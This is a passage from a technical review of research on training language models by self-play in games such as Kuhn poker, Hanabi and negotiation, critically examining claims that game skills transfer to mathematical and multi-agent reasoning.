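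The classification captures the form of the reasoning, and wrong reasoning can have the same form. Liu and colleagues illustrate case analysis with the equation *m*² + 2·3ⁿ = *m*(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The model tries *n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, finds the solutions *m* = 6 and *m* = 9 for *n* = 3, and dismisses all larger values in one line. But *n* = 5 gives two more solutions, *m* = 9 and *m* = 54. In the expected-value example, the model multiplies the averages of two numbers to get the average of their product. This is not valid in general because the numbers come from a permutation and so are not independent. In the poker example of pattern recognition, the model considers betting with a jack to exploit an opponent who calls aggressively, although a bluff works only if the opponent folds.

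Some of the growth in case analysis may only be a change in layout. In another example, the model answers a three-part question about the age of the universe. Early in training it answers the parts in continuous text, and later it puts them under the headings "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3". The parts came from the question, so the model did not have to discover any cases.

All the game records in the analysis come from Kuhn poker, so they cannot show that different games teach different patterns. A model trained on tic-tac-toe might use expected values in its mathematics solutions just as often. The records also cover only games that the player won, so they cannot show whether winners reasoned differently or merely held better cards. The sample is small, too. If the 290 games are divided evenly among the three stages, the 35 per cent for pattern recognition has a standard error of about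 5 points, so the "amplification" to 45 per cent is a rise of only about two standard errors.

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to compare the two domains, they also gave it a strong hint about the conclusion. They wrote in the prompt that patterns found in both domains "show transfer" and asked it to explain why some transfer well. They checked some of the classifications by hand, which can catch mislabelled traces but does not test whether shared patterns show transfer.

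The patterns became more common as the scores rose, but many other things about the model also changed during training. A more direct test would be to prompt the starting model, before it has played any games, to split problems into cases. If its score rose by several points, case analysis would be a credible explanation for part of the gain. Otherwise, the pattern would look more like a by-product of training.

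### Specialists on unseen games

Liu and colleagues also matched each training game with an unseen game that they thought needed the same skill. They matched tic-tac-toe with Snake, in which players steer snakes around a grid to collect apples without crashing. They matched Kuhn poker with Pig Dice, in which players roll a die repeatedly and add up the points, but lose the turn's points if they roll a 1. They matched negotiation with Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other in conversation.

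The three specialists then played one another. Among the training games, each won most often at its own, with win rates between 57.5 and 64.2 per cent. The table shows their win rates on the unseen games against the other two specialists combined.

| Specialist | Snake (%) | Pig Dice (%) | Truth and Deception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.0 | 56.7 | 48.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 42.5 | 91.7 | 45.4 |
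| Simple Negotiation | 41.0 | 1.1 | 55.8 |

Each of the three specialists comes first at the game matched with the one it trained on, as the mapping predicts. If all three were equally likely to come first at each game, this would happen once in 27 times, so the result is some evidence for the mapping.

The matching is debatable, though, because the skill tags from Guertler and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, suggest different pairs. Snake shares only the strategic planning tag with tic-tac-toe, and it also shares that tag with Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Truth and Deception shares three tags with Kuhn poker (bluffing, estimating uncertainty, and theory of mind, or reasoning about what others know and want) but only two with Simple Negotiation. By that count, the poker specialist should have done best at Truth and Deception, but it came last.

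Games against an outside opponent give a different picture. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the models played Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, with these win rates on unseen games:

| Model | Liar's Dice (%) | Connect Four (%) | Snake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 31.4 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 24.9 | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Negotiation specialist | 12.3 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
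| Trained on all three | 51.4 | 39.3 | 37.2 |

The tic-tac-toe specialist is the best of the three at Liar's Dice and the worst at Connect Four and Snake, the two grid games that should have suited it. Liu and colleagues expected skills from Kuhn poker to help at Liar's Dice, where players make rising claims about hidden dice and challenge claims they don't believe. If each figure comes from 512 games, the number Liu and colleagues give for their tests on unseen games, its standard error is about 2 points. The tic-tac-toe specialist's lead over the poker specialist at Liar's Dice is then probably real, and so is its 8-point deficit at Connect Four. The differences at Snake could be chance, but they don't support the tic-tac-toe specialist's win at that game in direct play against the other specialists.

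The revised version uses a stronger model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, as the opponent, and the specialists are within 3 points of one another on every unseen game. These results show almost no specialisation, and the earlier results contradict the mapping.

In the June results, every specialist gains at least 10 points over the starting model on both Connect Four and Snake, whichever game it trained on. Part of this gain may come from learning to submit valid moves, which would help in any game.

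The three-game model does best on all three unseen games, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to a combination of complementary skills. In their blog post, they report averages on unseen games of 44.9 per cent for this model and 34.4 for the best specialist, but those averages also include the three training games. On the unseen games alone, the averages are 42.6 and 32.6. Most of this lead comes from Liar's Dice, where the three-game model beats the best specialist by 20 points. It leads by 2.4 points on Snake and 0.2 on Connect Four.

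### The negotiation specialist at Pig Dice

The specialists differ most in Pig Dice, where the negotiation specialist wins only 1.1 per cent of its games against the others. Oddly, it wins 98.6 per cent of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, about the same share as the other specialists.

Pig Dice rewards an expected-value calculation. If a player has *t* points at stake, another roll adds (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 20/6 points on average and loses *t*/6, so rolling again raises the expected score as long as *t* is below 20. A player who always stops at 20 wins roughly 46 per cent of games against a perfect player. Luck therefore decides most games between two competent players, and their win rates should be fairly close to 50 per cent.

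The specialists' win rates are much further apart. If each pair played the same number of games, the other two specialists must each have beaten the negotiation specialist at least 97.8 per cent of the time. The poker specialist's overall win rate of 91.7 per cent then implies that it won about 85 per cent of its games against the tic-tac-toe specialist. Gaps this large suggest that the losing side made serious errors, since a slightly better sense of the odds raises a win rate by only a few percentage points.

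One such error would be to stop after every roll. A player who does this earns 3.3 points per turn and needs about 30 turns to reach the usual target of 100, while a player who stops at 20 earns 8.1 and needs about 13. The overcautious player would win at most about one game in a hundred against the other, much like the negotiation specialist. But it would easily beat an opponent who hardly ever stops and so keeps losing its points for the turn by rolling a 1. If Gemini plays like that, the two results are compatible, because the negotiation specialist can be far worse than the other specialists and still far better than Gemini.

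Invalid moves could produce the same pattern. Suppose Gemini tends to break the required format early in a game, the negotiation specialist tends to break it later, and the other specialists break it later still or never. The negotiation specialist would then beat Gemini and lose to the other specialists, regardless of what any of them understood about dice. Guertler and colleagues caution that results in their games depend partly on whether a model understands the rules and format.

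The game records could settle this by showing at what totals each model stops and how many games end with an invalid move. Without that information, the poker specialist's 91.7 per cent is weak evidence that poker taught it probability, even though it is the most striking figure in favour of the mapping between games and skills.

### Accuracy by branch of mathematics

The mapping implies differences in particular branches of mathematics, and scores on whole tests are weak evidence about those. In the June version, the tic-tac-toe and poker specialists are within one point of each other on MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and GPQA-Diamond, but they could still have separate skills. MATH500 has only 41 geometry problems and 38 on counting and probability. If the tic-tac-toe specialist solved four more of the geometry problems and the poker specialist solved four more of the counting and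 probability problems, the differences would cancel out in the total scores.

The negotiation specialist scores highest of the three on OlympiadBench (41.2 per cent, against 38.5 for tic-tac-toe and 38.4 for poker) and lowest on Minerva Math (36.0, against 42.6 and 42.4). Neither test isolates optimisation, so these differences also provide little evidence about which skill each game teaches.

A better test would compare each specialist's accuracy by branch. Let *G* be accuracy on geometry and *P* accuracy on probability, with subscripts T and K for the tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker specialists. The mapping predicts that

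*D* = (*G*_T − *G*_K) − (*P*_T − *P*_K)

is positive. If one specialist is simply better at all mathematics by the same amount, that advantage cancels out. If both games teach the same general habits, *D* should be close to zero.

MATH500 is too small for this. *D* has a standard error of about 10 points, assuming accuracy around 75 per cent, one attempt per problem and a correlation of one half between the two models' results, which is typical when two models answer the same questions. The full test set that MATH500 comes from has 479 geometry problems and 474 on counting and probability, which lowers the standard error to about 3 points. *D* would still have to reach 5 to 6 points to be statistically significant, more than half of the 8.4 points that the three-game model gained on MATH500 in the June version. Averaging many attempts per problem would help, and each game would need several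 training runs to separate its effect from random variation between runs.

Such breakdowns are practical, since researchers who trained models on arcade games have published results by branch of mathematics, and Li and colleagues report gains by type of ability for their invented games. A breakdown for negotiation would take more work, because the full test set has no optimisation category, so someone would have to pick out suitable problems before seeing the specialists' answers.

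## MARSHAL: adding a cooperative game

Liu and colleagues scored all their games as zero-sum, so their results don't show whether a game with a teammate would teach a model something different. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *MARSHAL*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative game Hanabi, and one more copy on all three. They tested each copy on reasoning problems, alone and in multi-agent systems, where several instances of a model discuss a problem before answering.

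Qwen3-4B has already been trained to follow instructions and reason at length. It starts at 87.6 per cent on MATH500, compared with 73.4 per cent for the base model used in most of the SPIRAL experiments. Self-play added only 1 to 2 points to the SPIRAL models that had already had further training, so large gains are unlikely here.

### The games and their larger relatives

Yuan and colleagues paired each training game with a larger held-out game of the same type.

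| Training game | Held-out game | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Four in a row on a 6×7 grid |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | Six cards, two betting rounds, one shared card |
| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | Three colours instead of two, five cards in hand instead of three |

Each specialist does better than the other two at the game related to the one it trained on. The multi-game model, which Yuan and colleagues call the generalist, scores 28.7 points higher than the starting model at Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 points higher at Simple Hanabi, on a scale where 100 is optimal play.

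*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed full Hanabi as a test for AI because it combines pure cooperation with hidden information. Mini Hanabi is far easier. It has two colours, each with three 1s and one 2. Two players hold three cards each, leaving two in the draw pile, and they share three hint tokens and three lives. The best possible score is 4, and the players score 0 if they lose all three lives.

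Players can do well at this game without communicating. They draw a new card after each play, so the pile is empty after two plays, and in standard Hanabi each player then has one more turn. (The software must allow these turns, because otherwise no pair could score above 2.) A pair that ignores all hints and plays a random card every turn therefore plays four cards. Six of the eight cards are 1s, so the first play succeeds three times out of four. The pair scores 161/70 = 2.3 points on average across the 70 possible sets of four cards and their orders.

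The Hanabi specialist averages 2.22 points, up from 1.20 for the starting model but still slightly below the score of two players who ignore each other. Some of the shortfall may come from games it forfeits with invalid or overlong replies. Even so, its score is no evidence that it learned to interpret a teammate's hints.

The tic-tac-toe specialist averages 2.02 points at Mini Hanabi and the Kuhn poker specialist 1.80, although neither trained with a teammate. Their gains are about 80 and 60 per cent of the Hanabi specialist's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tic-tac-toe teaches turn-based planning, but keeping replies short also matters. Training normally rewards shorter replies. Without this reward, the tic-tac-toe specialist's Mini Hanabi score fell from 50 to 38 per cent of the maximum, and the share of games it lost through overlong replies rose from 10 to 20 per cent. If those games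 score zero, the extra losses explain about half of the fall.

### Credit for each turn and each role

Yuan and colleagues start from a common algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It collects a group of games, subtracts the group's average outcome from each game's outcome, and divides by the standard deviation. In the simplest form of GRPO, every turn in a game receives the resulting value as its advantage.

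That is a poor fit for Hanabi, where points arrive during the game and a move cannot have caused the points before it. Yuan and colleagues therefore add up the rewards from each turn onward and subtract the average of these sums:

*R*ₖ = *r*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + *r*_K

*A*ₖ = *R*ₖ − mean(*R*)

Suppose a player's four turns earn 0, 1, 0 and 1 points. The sums from each turn to the end of the game are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the average is 1.5, the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The last turn earned a point but has a negative advantage because the same average is used for every turn, and there is less left to win late in the game. This adds noise but does not bias the average update, since a failed last turn would have received −1.5.

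Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are scored only at the end, so the sum of rewards from each turn onward is almost the same. The differences come from two auxiliary rewards, 0.05 for a valid move and up to 0.5 for a short reply.

The other change is to keep a separate average for each player role, as SPIRAL does. In tic-tac-toe, a shared average would be too low for the first player and too high for the second. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of models with different jobs, where some roles consistently receive more than the overall average and others less. In Hanabi, both players receive the same points, so their averages are nearly equal and a shared one works for both. A shared average should also work in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), which separates the averages by role even though every role in a run receives the same reward.

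The game results are consistent with this. Without separate averages, the Kuhn poker specialist's score at Leduc Hold'em falls from 63 to 29, while the Hanabi specialist's score at Simple Hanabi falls only from 33.9 to 32.1.

The reasoning scores do not follow the same pattern. Without separate averages, the specialists' mean scores on seven reasoning tests rise slightly: from 63.5 to 63.9 for tic-tac-toe, from 61.4 to 63.8 for Kuhn poker and from 62.1 to 62.8 for Hanabi. In SPIRAL, the model lost most of its mathematical ability without them. MARSHAL may have avoided a similar collapse because it penalises drift from the starting model, which SPIRAL does not.

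### Reasoning scores for a single model

Four of the seven tests come from the SPIRAL experiments: MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and GPQA-Diamond. The other three are GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (algebra problems with five options) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and technology). The SPIRAL row shows Yuan and colleagues' baseline, a model trained only on zero-sum games.

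| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without AQUA-RAT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.74 | 64.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 66.4 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 63.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 64.4 |
| All three | 62.79 | 64.6 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 65.8 |

The Hanabi specialist ranks between the two competitive specialists, and the two best models never played a cooperative game. By these numbers, a model doesn't need the cooperative game to do well, and training on it does no harm.

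The gains are uncertain. The AIME and AMC scores are consistent with one attempt per problem. If so, the calculation used for SPIRAL gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference between two models' averages. That difference would have to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, and no model in the table beats the starting model by that much.

AQUA-RAT also contributes a lot to the gains. The starting model scores 39.8 per cent on it when working alone but 80.7 per cent in a debate system with a different grader, so many of its answers were probably correct but in a format the first grader could not parse. With AQUA-RAT excluded, the Hanabi specialist's gain shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.2, and the Kuhn poker specialist scores below the starting model.

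The poker result is also relevant to the idea that poker teaches probability. MARSHAL bases the reward on chips, so expected-value calculations matter more than in SPIRAL. Yet its poker specialist has the lowest average of the three specialists.

MARSHAL also trained specialists against fixed opponents. For tic-tac-toe, the opponent was a tree-search program, which chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue. This model is worse at Connect Four than the self-play specialist, but it averages 65.9 on the reasoning tests, the highest single-model score in the study. Its 5.1-point gain is larger than noise would usually produce, though luck probably contributed because this was the best of 13 trained models.

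This result counts against the view that self-play is essential for transfer. It also fits the explanation that SPIRAL's fixed opponents failed because they were too hard to beat early on. The starting Qwen3-4B already averages +0.40 against the tree-search program when it moves first, so it can learn from wins as well as losses from the beginning.

After training on Kuhn poker against the fixed opponent, which played the Nash equilibrium, the model lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and scored zero on both versions of Hanabi, probably because it no longer produced valid moves. Its reasoning average was still 59.9, less than a point lower than before training. A model can apparently lose its ability to play other games while keeping nearly all its ability to solve mathematics problems.

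### Debate and collaboration

Yuan and colleagues' main claim concerns multi-agent systems. They use two, a debate system called MAD and a collaborative one built with AutoGen.

MAD comes from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), which found that a model asked to reflect on its own answer tends to stick to it even when it is wrong. In MAD, an affirmative debater proposes an answer, and a negative debater, prompted to disagree, gives its own. After each round, a judge decides whether the debaters have reached a solution. If they run out of rounds, the judge picks an answer from the whole debate.

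*AutoGen* (2023) is a framework for conversations between models. Yuan and colleagues use the version in *MASLab*, a code collection by Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025). In this version, an assistant and a model acting for the user work through a problem and can run code.

| Model | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (collaboration) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 73.41 | 80.05 |
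| Tic-tac-toe | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 75.96 | 82.15 |

These scores are 10 to 20 points higher than the same models' scores alone, but the multi-agent systems do not necessarily improve the models' reasoning. Yuan and colleagues graded the single-model answers with scripts and the multi-agent answers with MASLab, which by default uses another model to check them. Huang and colleagues found that one system's score on a mathematics test fell from 79.0 to 25.6 per cent when they replaced a model grader with a rule-based one. When they graded both the same way, AutoGen averaged about 5 points less than a single model. Training games should therefore be compared only within the same column.

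The multi-game model has the best average in both systems, with gains of 3.5 and 3.0 points over the starting model. Each gain is about two standard errors, so some improvement is likely. But Yuan and colleagues trained this model on three times as many game records as each specialist (76,800 versus 25,600), because each update used 128 records per game. Its lead could come from the variety of games, the extra training, or both.

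MARSHAL repeated the three-game training with Qwen3-8B and found gains of 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen. It didn't train single-game specialists of that size, so these results don't show which game helped.

### Matching games to systems

In conference slides from March 2026, Yuan and colleagues state that competitive games transfer best to competitive systems and cooperative games to cooperative ones. The debate scores fit this claim, as both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist, by 1.3 and 0.8 points. In AutoGen, a cooperative system, the evidence is mixed, as the Hanabi specialist beats the tic-tac-toe specialist by 1.4 points but ties with the Kuhn poker specialist at 81.54, even though poker has no teammate.

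On average, the two competitive specialists lead the Hanabi specialist by 1.1 points in debate and trail it by 0.7 in AutoGen. Together, these gaps amount to a 1.8-point effect in the predicted direction, with a standard error of about 2, so the effect could easily be chance. The Hanabi specialist's lead over the tic-tac-toe specialist in AutoGen comes entirely from solving two more AIME problems and two more AMC problems, and it ties or slightly trails on the other five tests.

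The appendix also reports results for six more specialists, three trained without turn-by-turn sums and three without separate role averages. These are not exact repeats, but they show whether the pattern holds when the algorithm changes. The labels for the two systems seem to be swapped in these rows, because the AIME scores under "MAD" match the usual AutoGen scores and vice versa. The table below corrects for this.

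| System and training change | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no turn-by-turn sums | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| Debate, no separate roles | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AutoGen, no turn-by-turn sums | 79.4 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| AutoGen, no separate roles | 79.2 | 79.0 | 80.3 |

The competitive specialists no longer have a clear lead in debate. In AutoGen, the Hanabi specialist ranks last after one change and first after the other. If the original labels are right, one set of three still supports the claim and the other contradicts it.

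MAD also may not be competitive. The prompts set up an argument but give the debaters' objective as "to find the correct answer". The test counts only whether the final answer is right, so both debaters succeed or fail together, which makes the payoffs closer to those of Hanabi than poker.

### Training without Hanabi

Yuan and colleagues' strongest argument for cooperative games is a comparison with a model they trained with the same algorithm on only tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. That model scores 80.34 in AutoGen, while the model trained on all three games scores 82.15. The scores are closer in debate, at 75.24 and 75.96. Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are necessary for transfer to cooperative tasks.

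The Kuhn poker specialist's score contradicts this, because it reaches 81.54 in AutoGen without any cooperative training. Its gain over the starting model is 80 per cent of the three-game model's gain. If all these differences were real, adding tic-tac-toe to poker would lower the score by 1.2 points, and then adding Hanabi would raise it by 1.8. Noise is a simpler explanation, because the standard error of a difference in AutoGen is about 1.5 points and two AIME problems account for more than half of the 1.8-point increase.

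The two-game model's play at Mini Hanabi suggests that something else went wrong in its training. It scores only 24 per cent of the maximum, below the starting model's 30. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leaving out Hanabi. But the tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker specialists also trained without Hanabi and score 50 and 45 per cent, and training on both games should not make a model so much worse than training on just one of them.

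Another model in the same appendix was trained on all three games, including Hanabi, but with SPIRAL's method of computing advantages. It scores 80.39 in AutoGen, almost the same as the two-game model, so including a cooperative game was not enough either. It also scores only 25 per cent of the maximum in Mini Hanabi.

A cleaner experiment would replace Hanabi with a third competitive game instead of removing it. Both models would then train on three games and the same number of records, and several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance.

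### Role understanding and intent recognition

Yuan and colleagues also looked for skills from the games in the models' reasoning traces. The first is role understanding. In tic-tac-toe, the specialist trained on that game writes that it moves second and should concentrate on blocking. As the negative debater in MAD, the same model writes that its role is to look for a different answer and convince the judge. But the prompt already states that it is the negative side and disagrees, so following instructions is enough to explain this. The behaviour is also harmful whenever the affirmative side is right.

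The second is intent recognition. In Hanabi, a teammate points out the specialist's only red card, and the specialist considers whether this means it should play the card. In AutoGen, an assistant answers 17.5 m/s but omits the agreed word for ending the conversation, and the specialist considers whether the assistant is unsure. The two inferences are similar, but the assistant may have left the word out by mistake. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the starting model reasons this way, so the examples cannot show that training on Hanabi produced the habit.

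They also compared how the starting model and the multi-game model fail in debates on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek-R1 sorted the failures into system design problems, such as formatting errors and repetition; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another's input or drifting off the task; and poor checking of the result. Design problems fell by about 7 per cent and misalignment by 11.5 per cent, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that the model learned to take other agents' input into account.

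The multi-game model also answered more questions correctly, 90 of the 198 compared with the starting model's 75. If the percentages refer to all debates, the higher score alone would cause some decline in each category. The comparison can't separate Hanabi's contribution from those of the other two games. On this test, the Hanabi specialist answered 76 questions correctly in debate, one more than the starting model, and 89 in AutoGen, five fewer than the starting model.

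## Negotiation and cooperation when payoffs are not zero-sum

The games in the experiments so far differ in content as well as payoff. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a single bargaining game and changed only the players' rewards. They measured how well the models bargained and did not test mathematics, but their design isolates the effect of payoff better than SPIRAL or MARSHAL does.

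### One bargaining game with three objectives

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth and can score at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, and then each secretly submits a claim. If the two claims add up exactly to the full set of items, each player scores the value of its share. Otherwise both score zero.

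Liao and colleagues give the first player a reward of *X* + λ*Y* and the second *Y* + λ*X*, where *X* and *Y* are the values of the first and second players' items. The game is the original mixed-motive one when λ = 0, fully cooperative when λ = 1, and zero-sum when λ = −1.

Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, and Ben values them at 4, 0 and 2. If Ann takes the hats and Ben takes the rest, Ann's items are worth 6 and Ben's 10. Their rewards are 6 and 10 in the mixed-motive game, 16 each in the cooperative game, and −4 and +4 in the zero-sum game. None of the 24 possible splits gives them equal scores, so in the zero-sum game every deal leaves one of them, here Ann, worse off than no deal, much as in SPIRAL's zero-sum version of Simple Negotiation.

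The training loop is simpler than the reinforcement learning in SPIRAL. GPT-3.5 plays 500 games against itself, which gives 1,000 dialogues, one from each player's side. The model then trains to imitate only the dialogues with above-average rewards. The new model plays another 500 games, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. Unlike an update weighted by advantage, this method treats all above-average dialogues alike and does not make the text from bad ones less likely.

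| Objective | Score in self-play, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The highest possible average scores in self-play are 7.5 and 15 for the two non-zero-sum games. The average in the zero-sum game is always zero, so Liao and colleagues tested the model trained on that game against GPT-4 instead and found no improvement. In preliminary games with people, the zero-sum model failed to reach a deal about 95 per cent of the time.

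Most of the improvement in scores comes from completing more games. In mixed-motive self-play, the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 6.8 to 96.4 per cent. Dividing the average score by this share gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In the cooperative game, the score per deal rose from about 10 to 13, so the model also found better splits there. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, and learned little negotiation strategy.

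Dialogues grew much longer under the cooperative objective and shorter under the mixed-motive one. This could matter for transfer, because mathematics scores in SPIRAL collapsed when the model stopped writing out its reasoning. But Liao and colleagues measured the length of messages to the other player, which may not affect how a model works through a mathematics problem.

### The guarantee for zero-sum games

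Self-play has a theoretical guarantee only in zero-sum games. If two copies of a model reach a Nash equilibrium in such a game, no other opponent can push the model's average reward below what it gets against its copy. That opponent would gain whatever the model lost, and at an equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy. Self-play provably finds such strategies in certain two-player zero-sum games, given enough model capacity and computation.

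The argument fails when both players can lose at once. In the cooperative game, two copies could settle on using "hat" to mean "ball" and still reach perfect deals. Neither copy would gain by dropping this convention alone, but the convention would ruin a game with a person.

In practice, the cooperative model did well with people, while the zero-sum model developed a private convention. It began to submit the items that the *other* player should receive. When two copies both do this, their claims still match each other, but they rarely match anyone else's.

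Liao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of rewarded games. If 6.8 per cent of the first 500 games end in a deal, there are 34 deals. These give up to 68 dialogues to imitate in the mixed-motive game, where both sides of a deal can score above average, but up to 34 in the zero-sum game, where at most one side can. Liao and colleagues therefore also kept deals in which both players scored zero, but a few odd successes could still dominate the training data.

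The guarantee would not have been very useful here anyway. A player who always claims every item can never lose the zero-sum game, because a deal happens only if the opponent claims nothing. This strategy is optimal in the sense of the guarantee, but it requires no bargaining or thought about the other player's values.

### Greedy play in mixed-motive games

Mixed-motive games can have equally simple solutions. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several models by self-play on games where selfish play benefits a player in the short run but lowers the players' combined score. In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. A coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and a private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who gets the higher value. The players exchange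 messages and then claim coins. If the claims total more than ten, the software divides the coins in proportion to them.

If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. When each player trained on its own reward, self-play ended at 27.5, because the players reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins. When both trained on the sum of the rewards (λ = 1), they averaged 49.9 with each other. But against a greedy player, the cooperative player averaged only 17.5, while the greedy one averaged 50.6.

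This also explains why players did not become greedy in Deal or No Deal under the mixed-motive objective. If both players claim everything in that game, they get nothing, so training steers them away from doing so. In Trust-and-Split, two players who claim everything still share the coins. The rule for failed agreements therefore affects what a model learns, even when both games are mixed-motive.

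Piche and colleagues avoided the greedy outcome with a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces a player's advantage *A* with

*A* + βγ*A*′*S*.

Here *A*′ is the other player's advantage on the same turn, *S* is a discounted sum of the player's own earlier advantages, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ is the discount factor. Training favours moves that help the other player when the game has gone well for the player so far (*S* is positive), and moves that hurt the other player when it has gone badly (*S* is negative). The result resembles tit-for-tat. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy players, who got 30.0. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

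A model that always claims everything no longer needs to infer the other player's hand. If transfer depends on the reasoning a game requires, ordinary self-play on Trust-and-Split might therefore teach less than we would expect from its rules, and Advantage Alignment might teach more. Piche and colleagues measured only game rewards, so their results don't show whether this is true.

### Learning Hanabi from rated moves

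MARSHAL's Mini Hanabi is small enough for players to do well without communicating. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) used the full game with two to five players. They recorded games between language models and had models rate the possible moves in each position from −1 to 1. Their dataset, HanabiRewards, covers 560 games.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was trained with GRPO on about 6,000 positions from games that OpenAI's o3 had played, with 16 replies for each position. This is reinforcement learning but not self-play. The reward came from a language model's ratings instead of the final score, which in this respect makes the method closer to distillation from a stronger model.

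The average Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, from about 4.8 to 12.3 out of 25, when the prompt listed what each card could still be. When the model had to keep track of this itself, its score rose by 6.6 points. Ramesh and colleagues also tested it on four tasks outside Hanabi:

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing, two sets of 200 games | 61.0 and 60.5 | 73.0 and 71.5 |
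| EventQA, longest texts | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| IFBench, average of ten attempts | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| AIME 2025, average of ten attempts | 48.7 | 50.0 |

In group guessing, ten copies of the model each propose a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the two sets of games are independent, the combined gain of 11.5 points is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. EventQA tests memory for the order of events in long texts, which resembles keeping track of hints and cards. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

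AIME 2025 is the only mathematics test, and after training the model gave about four more correct answers in 300 attempts. Both before and after training, it solved 22 of the 30 problems at least once in ten attempts. Ramesh and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that the training did not harm the model's mathematical ability.

This is weak evidence against cooperative games, because SPIRAL's three zero-sum games raised the same starting model's average by only about 1 point. Comparing training on o3's ratings with ordinary self-play on full Hanabi would help, since a gain from the ratings might reflect o3's judgement more than the game.

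### Reinforcement learning for negotiation

Research on negotiation in 2026 has mostly aimed to make models better negotiators. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from SPIRAL's, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a fixed copy of the same starting model. The buyer has a private budget *B* and the seller a private cost *C*. If they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

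*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 gives a reward of 0.75. No deal gives zero, and offering more than the budget or breaking the format gives −1. When the budget exceeds the cost, both sides can gain from a deal, but each dollar off the price moves a dollar from the seller to the buyer.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between updates 12 and 20 its offers became so low that sellers walked away, and it then learned to concede. Later it lowered its opening offers again but kept the seller talking for longer, and about 90 per cent of feasible negotiations ended in a deal. On products it had not seen, its average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.402.

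The buyer also did well against a seller it had not trained with. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it earned 0.408, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 earned as the buyer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller to divide a limited number of messages among several buyers, and its strategy carried over to new bargaining styles and budgets. Both studies test transfer between negotiations, and neither includes a general reasoning test in its main experiments.

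*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) trained models of four sizes from Google's Gemma 4 family as sellers against fixed buyers. Their contracts have seven to ten terms. The parties want opposite things on some terms, such as price, but their priorities can differ on others, so both can gain by trading one term for another. The seller's reward is the contract's value to the seller, scaled from 0 to 1, with a penalty of 0.3 for no deal and small penalties for bad formatting and long negotiations.

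When every seller was trained at the same learning rate, the gain over the starting model rose from 0.001 for the smallest, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, to 0.078 for the largest, with 31 billion. Tripling the learning rate raised the gain of the 4.5-billion-parameter seller from 0.023 to 0.089, even with about half as many updates. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each combination of size and learning rate once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

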